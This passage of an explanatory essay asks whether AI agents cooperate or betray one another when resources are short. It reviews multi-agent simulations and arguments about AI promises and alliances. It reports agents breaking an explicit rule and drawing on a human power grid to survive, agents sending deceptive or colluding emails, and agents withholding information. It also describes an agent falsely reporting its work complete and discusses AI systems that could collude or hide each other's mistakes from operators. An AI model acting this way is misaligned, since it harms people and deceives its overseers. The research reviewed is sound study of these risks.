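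Estep compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, the idea that offspring can inherit what their parents acquired during life. A model can start out with habits that people took generations to develop, even though it never faced the pressures that produced them. If the comparison with dogs holds, human writing is the closest thing a language model has to a wolf ancestor, and Boudry notes that breeders have never fully removed wolf traits from dogs.

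Boudry and Estep both use this idea to explain away alarming behaviour. When a model lies or resists being shut down in a test, they think it is imitating what people do in that situation. Boudry cites Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google and compares a model that plays the villain in a story about rogue AI to one that professes love in a romance. Boudry thinks real deception requires a deceiver with something to gain, and that a model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

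A model that breaks a promise may only be imitating fiction, but that wouldn't help another agent that had relied on the promise. If an agent agrees to stop after five hours and then runs for eight, its partner loses three hours whether the agent was selfish or was following the plot of a thriller. Imitation is therefore a poor defence of the claim that agents have little reason to defect, because it would mean they could defect without a reason.

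The two explanations make different predictions. An agent that only maximizes its payoff should behave the same way whether its instructions describe the other agent as a colleague or a rival, as long as the payoffs and the other agent's likely behaviour don't change. An agent that has learned human habits might become suspicious just because the other agent is called a rival. It might also keep a promise that it could profitably break, as many people do.

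Later training partly determines which habits survive. Developers usually reward models for being helpful and honest with users, and some reward each agent for the whole group's result, which can also produce cooperation. Either kind of training may make a model less likely to act on what it learned about betrayal without erasing it, and this effect may be limited to situations like those in training.

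### Copies, readable code and commitments

AI agents also have ways of trusting each other that people lack. For example, an agent's partner may be an exact copy of it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, two copies that are certain to choose alike get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they betray each other, so an agent might reason that it should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning *superrationality* in 1985.

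The copies don't have to match perfectly for cooperating to be better. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability *p*, whichever choice that is, then cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The standard objection is that an agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. Whatever the copy does, defecting still earns more, and many game theorists would recommend it.

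AI agents with identical code can also have different goals. Two copies would be on the same side if both wanted to clean up a river, but not if each wanted to win a contract for a different client. Their different instructions would also make them less likely to choose alike. If AI systems started to evolve on their own, copies would have another reason to help each other. Their relatedness would be 1, so Hamilton's rule would favour helping whenever the benefit to the copy exceeded the cost to the helper.

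Agents that are not copies could cooperate if they could read each other's code. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a way to do this in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, published on their website If Anyone Builds It. Researchers at their Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists.

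When FairBot meets another FairBot, each program's choice depends on the other's, which seems to leave them deadlocked. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they cooperate. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate. One can prove from the code that if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true, because each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem states that a system of logic that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So *P* has a proof, both programs find it, and both cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

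The researchers also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with programs like FairBot but exploits some that would cooperate with anyone. Reading other agents' code can therefore help an agent find ones to exploit as well as ones to cooperate with.

Nobody can prove anything comparable about a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that people only partly understand. Yudkowsky and Soares treat proof as a stand-in for whatever methods a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, might use to predict another. Less capable agents could rely on simpler commitments. For example, two agents could give their payments to a short program that releases the money only when both have done their part. Each would then need to understand only the program, not how the other agent thinks.

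Agents could also reduce the risk by exchanging a little at a time. An agent that hands over 100 files before being paid could lose all 100, but if it sends one file per payment, it can lose only one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two superintelligences doing something similar on a large scale, by jointly building a third system that both trust and gradually transferring power to it.

### Alliances between AIs with different goals

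Better ways for AI agents to make agreements would help people only if the agreements included people. Some proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on AI systems betraying each other. These proposals involve building several systems with different goals and rewarding each for reporting the others' misconduct, on the assumption that the systems have no loyalty to one another.

One argument against relying on AI agents to betray each other is that rivals often combine against a weaker party. Oligarchs who fear each other can still exploit the same population, and colonial powers with a long history of war sometimes cooperated in taking land. Rivals can cooperate without liking each other, as long as they can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with anyone else.

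Suppose a small tribe offers to help one of two invading nations against the other. The tribe's chief meets the invaders once a month, but they meet each other every day. By the chief's next visit, the nation that received the offer has hinted at it to gain an advantage in another negotiation, and the other nation has made a better offer. Similarly, AI systems might exchange thousands of messages in the time it takes a person to read one, some in forms that people couldn't recognise.

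The historical comparison shows that such alliances are possible but doesn't show that they are likely. Colonial powers also fought each other, sometimes alongside local allies. Faster communication gives an AI more chances both to make agreements and to lie. The argument also depends on the systems having lasting goals that people stand in the way of, and Boudry and Estep deny that current models do. It is strongest as a warning that different goals alone won't stop AI systems from forming alliances.

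### Promises to people

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would break its promises to people even if it could cooperate with other AIs. Their first reason is that they doubt training would give an AI the general dislike of cheating that people evolved. A reputation for keeping promises is valuable, but they argue that because the benefits come later, natural selection couldn't easily produce people who kept promises only when their reputation was at stake. A general dislike of cheating was an easier shortcut, which is why people sometimes keep a promise that no longer benefits them.

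Their second reason is that a superintelligence, once powerful enough, would have nothing to fear from people, so it would in effect be playing the last round of the game. An earlier promise could still matter if people had been able to tell in advance whether it would keep its word, and had refused to build it otherwise. But people can't understand an AI's mind well enough to tell.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare trusting an AI's promise to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. If the buyer can't tell them apart, the buyer gains on average only when more than 80% of the cars work. When too few do, even an honest dealer may sell nothing, and an AI that would keep its promise has the same difficulty.

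The argument about honour is the less secure of the two. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people, but they expect this to fail in a superintelligence. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and the prediction is little help in judging how a present-day agent will treat the agent it shares a machine with.

They also argue that a mature AI might not feel bound by promises made by an earlier version of itself, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at four. A more ordinary form of this problem could arise now if an operator replaces an agent with a newer model halfway through a deal. The new model may have no record of the old one's promise, or may not treat it as its own.

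Boudry agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI lacks the instincts that evolution gave people, but they draw opposite conclusions. Boudry thinks AI therefore lacks the urge to dominate, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it lacks the sense of honour that would restrain it if its goals conflicted with ours. AI could lack both, in which case its behaviour would depend on its goals, its training and the agreements that others could enforce.

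Good behaviour between AI agents also doesn't show how they would treat people. Agents that kept every promise to each other might hide one another's mistakes from their operators. An agent that reported another agent's mistake would let that agent down, but the operator would probably welcome the report.

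## Simulations that vary how much there is to share

Simulations let researchers change only the supply while keeping the agents and the rules the same, which is impossible with human ancestors. If agents without evolved instincts start to harm each other as the supply falls, competition for a limited resource is enough to cause the harm. If they treat each other just as well when supplies are short, the agent claim holds under the conditions most likely to refute it.

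### Fighting over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues had two agents play a simple video game called Gathering. The agents move around a grid and earn a point for each apple they collect, and each apple grows back after a fixed delay. They can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a set time. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to attack is to collect apples without competition while the rival is away.

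The agents were small neural networks that started by acting at random and learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. Nobody programmed them to fight or to share. The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a removed rival stayed away.

Agents became highly aggressive when they trained with scarce apples or when attacks removed rivals for a long time. They attacked less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose aiming at a rival takes four steps and removes it for 24 steps. If a patch yields one apple every two steps, two agents sharing it each get one apple every four steps. An attacker gives up one apple while it aims and gains six while its rival is away. But if apples are so plentiful that each agent can already pick one at every step, the attacker gives up four apples and gains none.

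Leibo and colleagues then had agents that had learned to fight play against agents that had learned to coexist. When the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. A fighter gained by removing a peaceful rival, who risked being removed repeatedly. Two fighters at least took turns having the apples to themselves. An agent could therefore learn to attack partly to protect itself, without any emotion resembling fear.

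More patient agents attacked more, because attacking meant getting fewer apples now but more later. When apples were very plentiful, however, even the most patient agents did not learn to attack. Patience makes an agent more willing to give something up now for a future gain, so it has the opposite effect on a selfish user of a fishery, who catches fewer fish now to have more later.

Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive in Gathering, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, another game in the study, two wolves can earn more by catching their prey together. Larger networks made these agents more cooperative, since hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

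Gathering is good evidence that scarcity can produce conflict without evolved instincts. But its agents learned only from their own scores, whereas a language model starts with habits from human writing and receives instructions in words. Gathering's agents also made no promises, so their attacks were defection rather than betrayal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) tests language models on writing strategies for Gathering, but keeps the regrowth time fixed.

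GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024), gave groups of language-model agents a renewable resource to share, and most groups failed to preserve it.

### A shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested how scarce a resource has to be before language models overuse it. In each run, four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 act as electricity users. Each has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 at night, so even if it stores its whole surplus, it is 2.75 kWh short. It can request the rest from a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full, the level at which it regrows fastest. It can also contribute some of its surplus to the reserve, or switch off up to 3 kWh of its demand. If the reserve runs short, the agents have to buy expensive electricity from the grid.

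The prompt told each agent to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasted. It also warned that draining the reserve would reduce its future capacity "for everyone, including you". It did not ask the agents to cooperate or preserve the reserve. The agents could not exchange messages or see what the others had taken, and they did not know the run would end after 24 rounds.

The researchers kept demand at 11 kWh a round in the main experiment and changed only how fast the reserve regrew. The table shows how far the reserve fell below half capacity, averaged over all rounds and ten runs. A shortfall of 0% means the reserve never dropped below half, and 100% would mean it was always empty. The columns give the demand-to-yield ratio, which is above 1 in a shortage. For comparison, the last two rows repeat the calculated results for selfish users, broken down by how much weight they give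 the next round.

| | 0.8 (abundance) | 1.0 (balance) | 1.1 (shortage) | 1.2 (worse shortage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 35.5% | 57.6% |
| Selfish users, 95% weight | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Selfish users, 90% weight | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 58.2% |

All three models kept the reserve at or very near half capacity until demand exceeded what it could regrow, and then overused it. In the worse shortage, the reserve ran out or almost ran out in 29 of 30 runs. The agents had to buy most of their grid electricity in the second half of the run, so the same agents that overused the reserve paid for it.

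The agents could have avoided this with small cuts. In the worse shortage, demand exceeded peak regrowth by 1.83 kWh, or about half a kilowatt-hour for each agent. Each could have saved that much by switching off about a sixth of its flexible demand.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the models behaved like "impatient optimisers". Patient selfish users would have preserved the reserve for their own later use, so selfishness alone does not explain the result. The models' shortfalls are closer to those of users who care less about the future. But the researchers do not claim to have measured how patient the models are. Poor planning, a limited understanding of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate could also have led to the same outcome.

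Grok's results have an even simpler explanation. If four agents store their whole surplus and ask for everything else they need every night, the study's equations give shortfalls of about 35% and 58% in the two shortages, almost exactly what Grok produced. That rule requires no planning, and under abundance it would also have left the reserve above half capacity, since the agents could not request more than they needed.

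Grok's agents may therefore have behaved much the same at every level of supply. If so, the shortage made a harmless habit harmful without making the agents greedier. That all three models succeeded under abundance is also weak evidence of restraint, because agents with no restraint would have succeeded too.

GPT did hold back somewhat. In the first twelve rounds of the worse shortage, its agents asked for only 4% more than the reserve's peak regrowth. That was still too much, because the reserve regrows more slowly once it falls below half capacity. GPT's reserve ran out in round 20 on average, compared with round 14 for Grok.

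The researchers also tried a faster-growing reserve with higher demand, keeping the ratio at 1.2, and the shortfalls rose to between 63% and 72%, so the result did not depend on slow regrowth. Letting the models reason for longer, with no change in their goal, reduced Gemini's shortfall in the worse shortage from 45.5% to 10.2% but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok.

### Breaking a rule to survive

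The agents in the energy study broke no rule by taking too much, but those in *Survival at Any Cost* could draw on a forbidden power grid. That paper's simulation, DECIDE-SIM, puts four copies of a model in a 13-turn game. Each agent uses one unit of energy a turn and shuts down for good if it runs out. It can take up to five units at a time from a shared battery or ten from the grid, which serves hospitals and homes. The prompt forbids using the grid because doing so directly harms humans.

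An agent needs 12.5 units to last the whole game. At the high supply level, each agent starts with 30 units and the battery holds another 30. At the medium level both figures are 15, and at the low level both are 10. Only the low level puts anyone's survival at risk, and even there everyone can survive if each agent takes 2.5 units from the battery.

The researchers tested 11 models, with ten runs at each level. Grid use changed significantly with supply in five models. The table shows the average number of times per run that the four agents used the grid, for these five models and two others.

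| Model | High supply | Medium supply | Low supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

How often agents took from the grid depended much more on the model than on the supply. Even with 30 units each, more than twice what they needed, o4-mini's agents spent about half their turns taking energy from the grid, so scarcity isn't the only cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents almost never did so at any supply level.

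The increases also track need less closely than they appear to. Qwen-2.5-72B's forbidden acts rose by 11.6 between high and low supply, but 7.9 of that rise came between high and medium supply, when every agent still had enough to survive. The other three models that used the grid most also changed more between high and medium supply than between medium and low. DeepSeek used the grid less at low supply than at medium.

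The agents may have been responding to a feeling of shortage, or at least to words that suggested one. When an agent had fewer than five units left, its prompt warned of a "personal crisis". An agent that started with 15 units could see this warning near the end of the game even though it was going to survive. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent with 16 units on the fifth turn called its power "dangerously low", though it needed at most nine to finish. People can also behave differently when they only feel short of something.

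The agents also took far more than they could use. In an average low-supply run, Qwen's agents drew 313 units from the grid, while all four together needed only 50 for the whole game.

Agents that used the grid harmed the people who depended on it. They did not betray the other agents, because they left more in the battery for them. The forbidden acts therefore show how readily a model breaks an explicit rule for its own gain, but not whether it would cheat a partner.

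How the agents shared energy shows more clearly how they treated each other. They could give energy away at a discussion table, but most models never did at low supply. GPT-4o-mini gave the most, averaging 1.6 gifts per run. Gifts were about as rare at high supply, when nobody needed them, so it is hard to say that scarcity made the agents less generous. But the low-supply runs show that real need did not prompt them to help.

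This did the most harm to models that obeyed the rule. Only 45% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents survived at low supply, although the battery held enough for all of them. The reported totals imply that they emptied it, so some must have taken more than their share. They also emptied it at the high and medium levels, when nobody needed any of it. Like Grok's agents with the reserve, they seem to have kept doing something that was harmless until supplies ran short.

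The researchers also tried to simulate a conscience in two of the worst-behaved models. After an agent used the grid, they added a message to its prompt telling it that it felt guilty and wanted to put things right. After it helped another agent, they added one describing satisfaction. At low supply, these messages cut the forbidden acts of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 36.0 to 8.2 per run and those of Qwen-2.5-72B from 31.3 to 6.9. Without the guilt messages, Gemini's total rose back to 33.1.

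Telling the agents in advance that they would feel guilty worked almost as well for Gemini but much less well for Qwen. Given this warning, some agents planned to break the rule and make up for it afterwards. A few sentences about guilt changed Gemini's behaviour more than the whole range of supply levels did, so it is hard to read the original results as evidence of a fixed instinct for survival. Newer models may behave quite differently from the ones in this study.

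### When a smaller supply does little harm

Some agents cope well with a smaller supply. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small language models used energy for every fragment of text they produced, including their reasoning. They could earn energy by answering exam questions, called "jobs". Harder questions gave more energy, and agents who correctly answered the same question split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy stopped working unless another agent donated some. The agents had to maximise their own energy in one condition and the group's total in the other.

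The researchers then cut the number of jobs from 12 a day to six. When the agents competed, the three smallest models still lasted all 30 days in every run. The two larger ones, which spent more energy, did badly at both levels:

| Average days active | 12 jobs | 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Three smallest models, competing | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, competing | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, competing | 5.2 | 7.2 |
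| Qwen3-8B, sharing a goal | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, sharing a goal | 10.4 | 9.8 |

Two of the smaller models even earned more per unit of energy when they shared a goal and had fewer jobs to choose from. Hansen and colleagues tentatively suggest that a shorter list made choosing easier. With only five runs per condition, some of the differences could be due to chance.

Halving the jobs may not have created scarcity. The six remaining jobs were worth 3,000 units of energy a day, and the five competing agents would have used about 1,070 if all had stayed active, so there was enough for everyone if they could answer the questions. The experiment shows that some agents can manage with less, but not how they would behave if there were too little for everyone.

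The agents' instructions affected donations much more than the number of jobs did. Competing agents donated nothing, whether there were 12 jobs or six. When the agents shared a goal, Gemma4-E4B spent 29% of its turns donating with 12 jobs and 24% with six. Most donations in the ordinary shared-goal runs went to the two larger models, and donors sometimes ran out of energy. Donating may have reflected poor judgement as well as kindness, since the larger models used energy so quickly. In another version, where larger models no longer used extra energy for their text, no agent ran out or donated.

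Hansen and colleagues also let agents pay ten units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in all, and only when competing. Sabotage used up an agent's turn, so the agent gave up a chance to earn. The researchers offered this option only with the usual 12 jobs, so it is unclear whether a shortage would make sabotage more common.

Competing agents did sometimes seem to work against each other less openly. Before each choice, every agent recommended actions to the others. When competing, agents more often recommended the same job to several rivals and chose a different one themselves. Rivals who followed this advice would have had to split the reward. This could have been a deliberate strategy or just bad advice.

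Restraint can be a mistake when a resource is plentiful. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues had groups of language-model agents fish a shared stock. The stock regrew slowly in a harsh setting and three times as fast in a rich one. Some agents started with an altruistic principle, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish were abundant. The agents could punish each other and vote on a rule for the group. They had to eat every round, and a run ended when the stock collapsed or any agent starved.

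In the harsh setting, groups of larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they started with altruistic principles. Groups of smaller models soon failed regardless of their principles. In the rich setting, smaller models often lasted longer with selfish principles, because the altruists sometimes caught too few fish and starved. Either greed or needless self-denial could end a run early, so an observer who looked only at survival time might mistake self-denial for greed.

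These differences are tentative, because each condition had only ten runs and the harsh setting showed no clear overall effect of starting with more altruists. But they are a reason not to treat low consumption as proof of good will, since leaving fish for others in a full lake does not help an agent that is starving.

Group rules may matter as much as the principles agents start with. Gupta and colleagues removed the agents' information about how well others were doing but still let them vote on a shared rule. Groups with selfish principles then lasted an average of 38 rounds out of a maximum of 50. With neither the vote nor the information, groups of all kinds lasted about 16. People in Leibbrandt and Lynham's experiment also preserved much more of a shared pool once they could vote to limit what each person took.

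### Lies and promises in a simulated market

Betrayal requires one agent to rely on another, which is more likely when they can talk and trade. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Each run usually had four agents, which sold to the same customers and could send each other money or goods. Their instructions were to run a profitable business, and neither encouraged nor prohibited deceiving competitors or colluding with them.

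A language model read the emails with the senders' identities hidden, and software checked factual claims against the simulation's records. Together they flagged 12.6% of the emails for false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to collude on prices. When an agent's stock was in the lowest quarter for that run, the odds that its email would be flagged were 1.58 times as high. At those odds, a 12% chance of being flagged would rise to about 18%.

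This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking scarcity with dishonesty towards other agents, but the link is fragile. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other models as judges, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. It almost disappeared when they counted only emails that all three judges flagged. Falling revenue, another sign of hardship, had no clear effect.

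The researchers did not control how much stock the agents had, either. An agent that manages its business badly might both run out of stock and make false statements. The link between shortages and false statements persisted when they compared the same agent at different times, which makes bad management a less likely explanation, though an agent might also become more careless during a shortage. About 65% of the flagged emails contained false claims. The main judge could check the agents' reasoning for 131 of these emails and found no clear intention to deceive in any of them.

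Being misled predicted misconduct better than being short of stock did. The odds that an agent would send a flagged email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the same competitor. An agent that lies because its stock is low could therefore start an exchange of bad behaviour that outlasts the shortage, although the study does not trace such a sequence.

The agents also broke many promises to send money or goods. They kept 57% of the promises they made in flagged emails and only 32% of those in ordinary ones, though some of the unkept promises may have been deals that fell through. The higher figure for flagged emails suggests that agents colluding or manipulating each other often meant what they offered. Li and colleagues do not report whether agents broke more promises when their stock was low, a comparison that would test whether scarcity leads to betrayal.

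### Which kinds of misconduct scarcity increases

The agents in these simulations did several different things, and scarcity did not affect them all in the same way, so the results can't all be described as AI agents turning on each other when resources run short.

| Conduct | What the agents did | Effect of scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse | Took more from a reserve than it could regrow | More depletion in all three models, though perhaps without a change in how much the agents tried to take |
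| Attack | Removed a rival to get its apples | More attacks by agents trained only on their own score; not tested in language models |
| Refusal to help | Kept spare energy while others ran out | No clear effect; donations depended much more on instructions |
| Rule-breaking | Took electricity that people needed | More in some models, often before anyone was truly short |
| Betrayal | Broke a promise that another agent relied on | Unknown, because no experiment compared broken promises at different levels of supply |

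The evidence that scarcity leads to overuse is the strongest, but overuse is the least informative about an agent's attitude to others. Four agents can ruin a reserve without ever communicating, even if each takes only what it needs. If they first agreed to take 2.3 kWh each, which the reserve could very nearly sustain in the worse shortage, an agent that then took 2.75 kWh would be breaking the agreement. Testing this version at several regrowth rates would show whether scarcity makes agents betray each other or only makes their ordinary habits more harmful.

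## Experiments in which helping costs nothing

When resources are short, an agent can gain at another's expense. The most direct way to test the claim about agents is to remove that gain and see whether they still let each other down. Yadav and colleagues did this with information, which an agent can share without losing it.

### Ten agents and a hundred pieces of information

The ten agents, all copies of one model, work in an imaginary company. They start with 100 pieces of information between them, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Each agent always has two tasks, each needing four pieces. In each of the 20 rounds the agents act in random order, and they can send as many requests, replies and finished tasks as they like.

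Let *sᵢ* be the number of tasks that agent *i* submits and *r* the payment for each task, which is $10,000. The agent's own revenue is

*Rᵢ* = *r* × *sᵢ*,

and the group's revenue, which the prompt tells the agents to maximise, is

*W* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*₁₀.

The formula for *Rᵢ* does not include the number of pieces an agent sends. If agent 3 sends agent 1 the last piece it needs for a task, *R*₁ and *W* both rise by $10,000 and *R*₃ stays the same. A selfish agent is therefore indifferent to sending the piece, while an agent that follows its instructions should always send it. Over 20 rounds, though, a selfish agent might keep a piece in the hope of trading it for one it needs.

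The group does best if each agent asks for whatever it lacks, sends whatever others ask for and submits each task as soon as it has all four pieces. An agent that makes its requests in one round can submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in all. A program that followed this policy averaged slightly more, 204, because copies of the information gradually spread through the group.

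Yadav and colleagues ran eight language models five times each. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of the 204-task maximum, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65% and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, although it is more capable than o3-mini. General ability had almost no relationship with the score across the eight models, though eight is too few to rule one out.

The gap between the best and worst models did not depend on the size of the group. With 20 agents, Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 73% of the maximum of about 400 tasks, and o3 reached 18%. o3 did slightly better with more time, reaching about a quarter of the maximum in runs of 30 rounds.

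### Unwilling or unable

A low score could mean that the agents refused to share or that they were bad at the task. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every piece that an agent lacked and the agents decided whether to reply, so a willing group should do well even if its members are bad at asking. In the other, software answered every request truthfully. The agents had only to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, which a competent group should do well even if its members would never have shared anything.

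The table gives the number of completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling.

| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
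| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

o3 reached 95% when software did the sharing and 15% when its agents did, so they evidently knew how to ask for information and use it. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the opposite problem. Its agents shared readily but were poor at asking.

Withholding does a lot of damage in this experiment because each task needs several pieces. o3's agents answered about 60% of requests. If an agent needs four pieces from others and has a 60% chance of getting each one, it gets all four at the first attempt only 13% of the time.

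The two versions separate willingness from competence less cleanly than they seem to. Automatic requests should not make a willing group do worse, yet o3-mini's performance fell from 50% to 17%. Its agents answered 95% of requests without automation, a higher share than Claude Sonnet 4's, but only 77% with it. They also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had every piece, down from 95%. Perhaps the large number of requests distracted them.

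o3's agents also submitted only 43% of their ready tasks in this version. Submitting all of them would have raised the score to roughly 36% of the ceiling. Poor execution therefore explains part of o3's failure, but most of the shortfall would remain.

### Talk of leverage

The prompt required each agent to write private notes explaining its strategy. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39% of o3's notes and 8% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the experiment had no market and every task carried the same reward.

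Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such notes may rationalise a choice the model made for other reasons. The notes also do not predict some of the results. Agents running o3-mini almost never wrote about bargaining, yet when requests were automatic they did nearly as badly as agents running o3.

Some of o3's agents may have misunderstood the rules. The published prompt instructs agents to "transfer" information without explaining that the sender keeps a copy. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", which would be sensible if sending a piece meant losing it. Agents could have noticed that the pieces they sent stayed on their own lists. But if an agent missed this, its caution would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it knows that it loses nothing by helping.

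Bargaining also works especially badly among copies of the same model. If two agents each wait for the other to send first, neither gets anything. A lone o3 agent might have done well among more generous partners, but in this experiment all the agents in a group were the same model.

### Getting agents to share

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies separately. The first gave agents an explicit protocol, which was to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks as soon as they could. The second paid the sender a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece it shared. The third hid other agents' revenues, which the prompt normally listed. The table shows the average number of tasks completed by six of the models.

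| Model | No remedy | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if its agents shared only when paid to. But even with the bonus, they answered only 69% of requests and reached about half the maximum output. Selfishness can't explain the remaining shortfall, because withholding pieces now cost the agents money, so purely selfish agents would have sent every piece they could.

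The protocol doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Yadav and colleagues see it mainly as a fix for incompetence, because it turns a vague goal into specific steps. But one of those steps is an instruction to send information, so the protocol could also have made agents more willing to share.

Hiding agents' revenues from one another did not change any payoffs, but o3-mini completed 29% more tasks and GPT-5-mini 49% more. Seeing what colleagues earn may be enough to make some agents compete, much as some people compete even when nobody is ranking them. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer tasks, perhaps because its agents had used the revenue list to follow the group's progress, but its results varied enough that the drop could be due to chance. The same change also removed public system messages and the agents' own earlier notes, so hiding revenues may not fully explain the results.

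More information about others does not always harm a group. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) compares six games played by copies of one model. Seeing more of what others did made groups worse off overall in games that rewarded free-riding, but never in games where individual and collective interests broadly agreed. Yadav and colleagues' experiment does not reward free-riding, so if the revenue list did harm some groups, their agents were probably treating a shared task as a contest.

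Developers can also train agents to share. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), three small models disclosed more of their private information after this training and ignored their teammates' contributions less often. But the measured rate of withholding hardly changed (18.5% against 18.7%).

### Broken promises with nothing to gain

Agents can also fail each other while trying to cooperate. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software, working on its own machine. The agents could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's code. The two features were always compatible, but they often required changes to the same part of the code. A program then merged the agents' work, and the pair succeeded only if both features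 passed their tests.

Pairs did much worse than one agent working alone on both features. GPT-5's success rate fell from 48% alone to 28% in pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 47% to 26%. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, adding more agents reduced success further, from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

Some models spent up to 20% of their steps on messages to other agents. These messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate, because two sets of edits can merge without conflict and still not work together.

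Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The remaining 26% involved poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

In one failure, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines of the code and later reported that its work was complete. The merged code did not contain the check, which its partner had relied on. The agent had nothing to gain from this, since a failed merge counted against both of them. A broken promise can therefore look like betrayal and harm the partner without being evidence of selfishness. Some of the unkept promises in the simulated vending-machine market may have been failures of the same kind.

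Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they cannot check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But a coding agent that can't see its partner's work has to take some claims on trust. Successful pairs often made trust easier by being specific, for instance by agreeing exactly which lines each would edit.

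Organising agents' work better can also improve their results. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a system in which each agent works on a separate copy of the code and has to pass tests before its changes enter the main version. On PaperBench, a test of reproducing published AI research, two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents working this way scored 63.3, compared with 57.2 for a single agent, but they cost about twice as much.

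### Newer models

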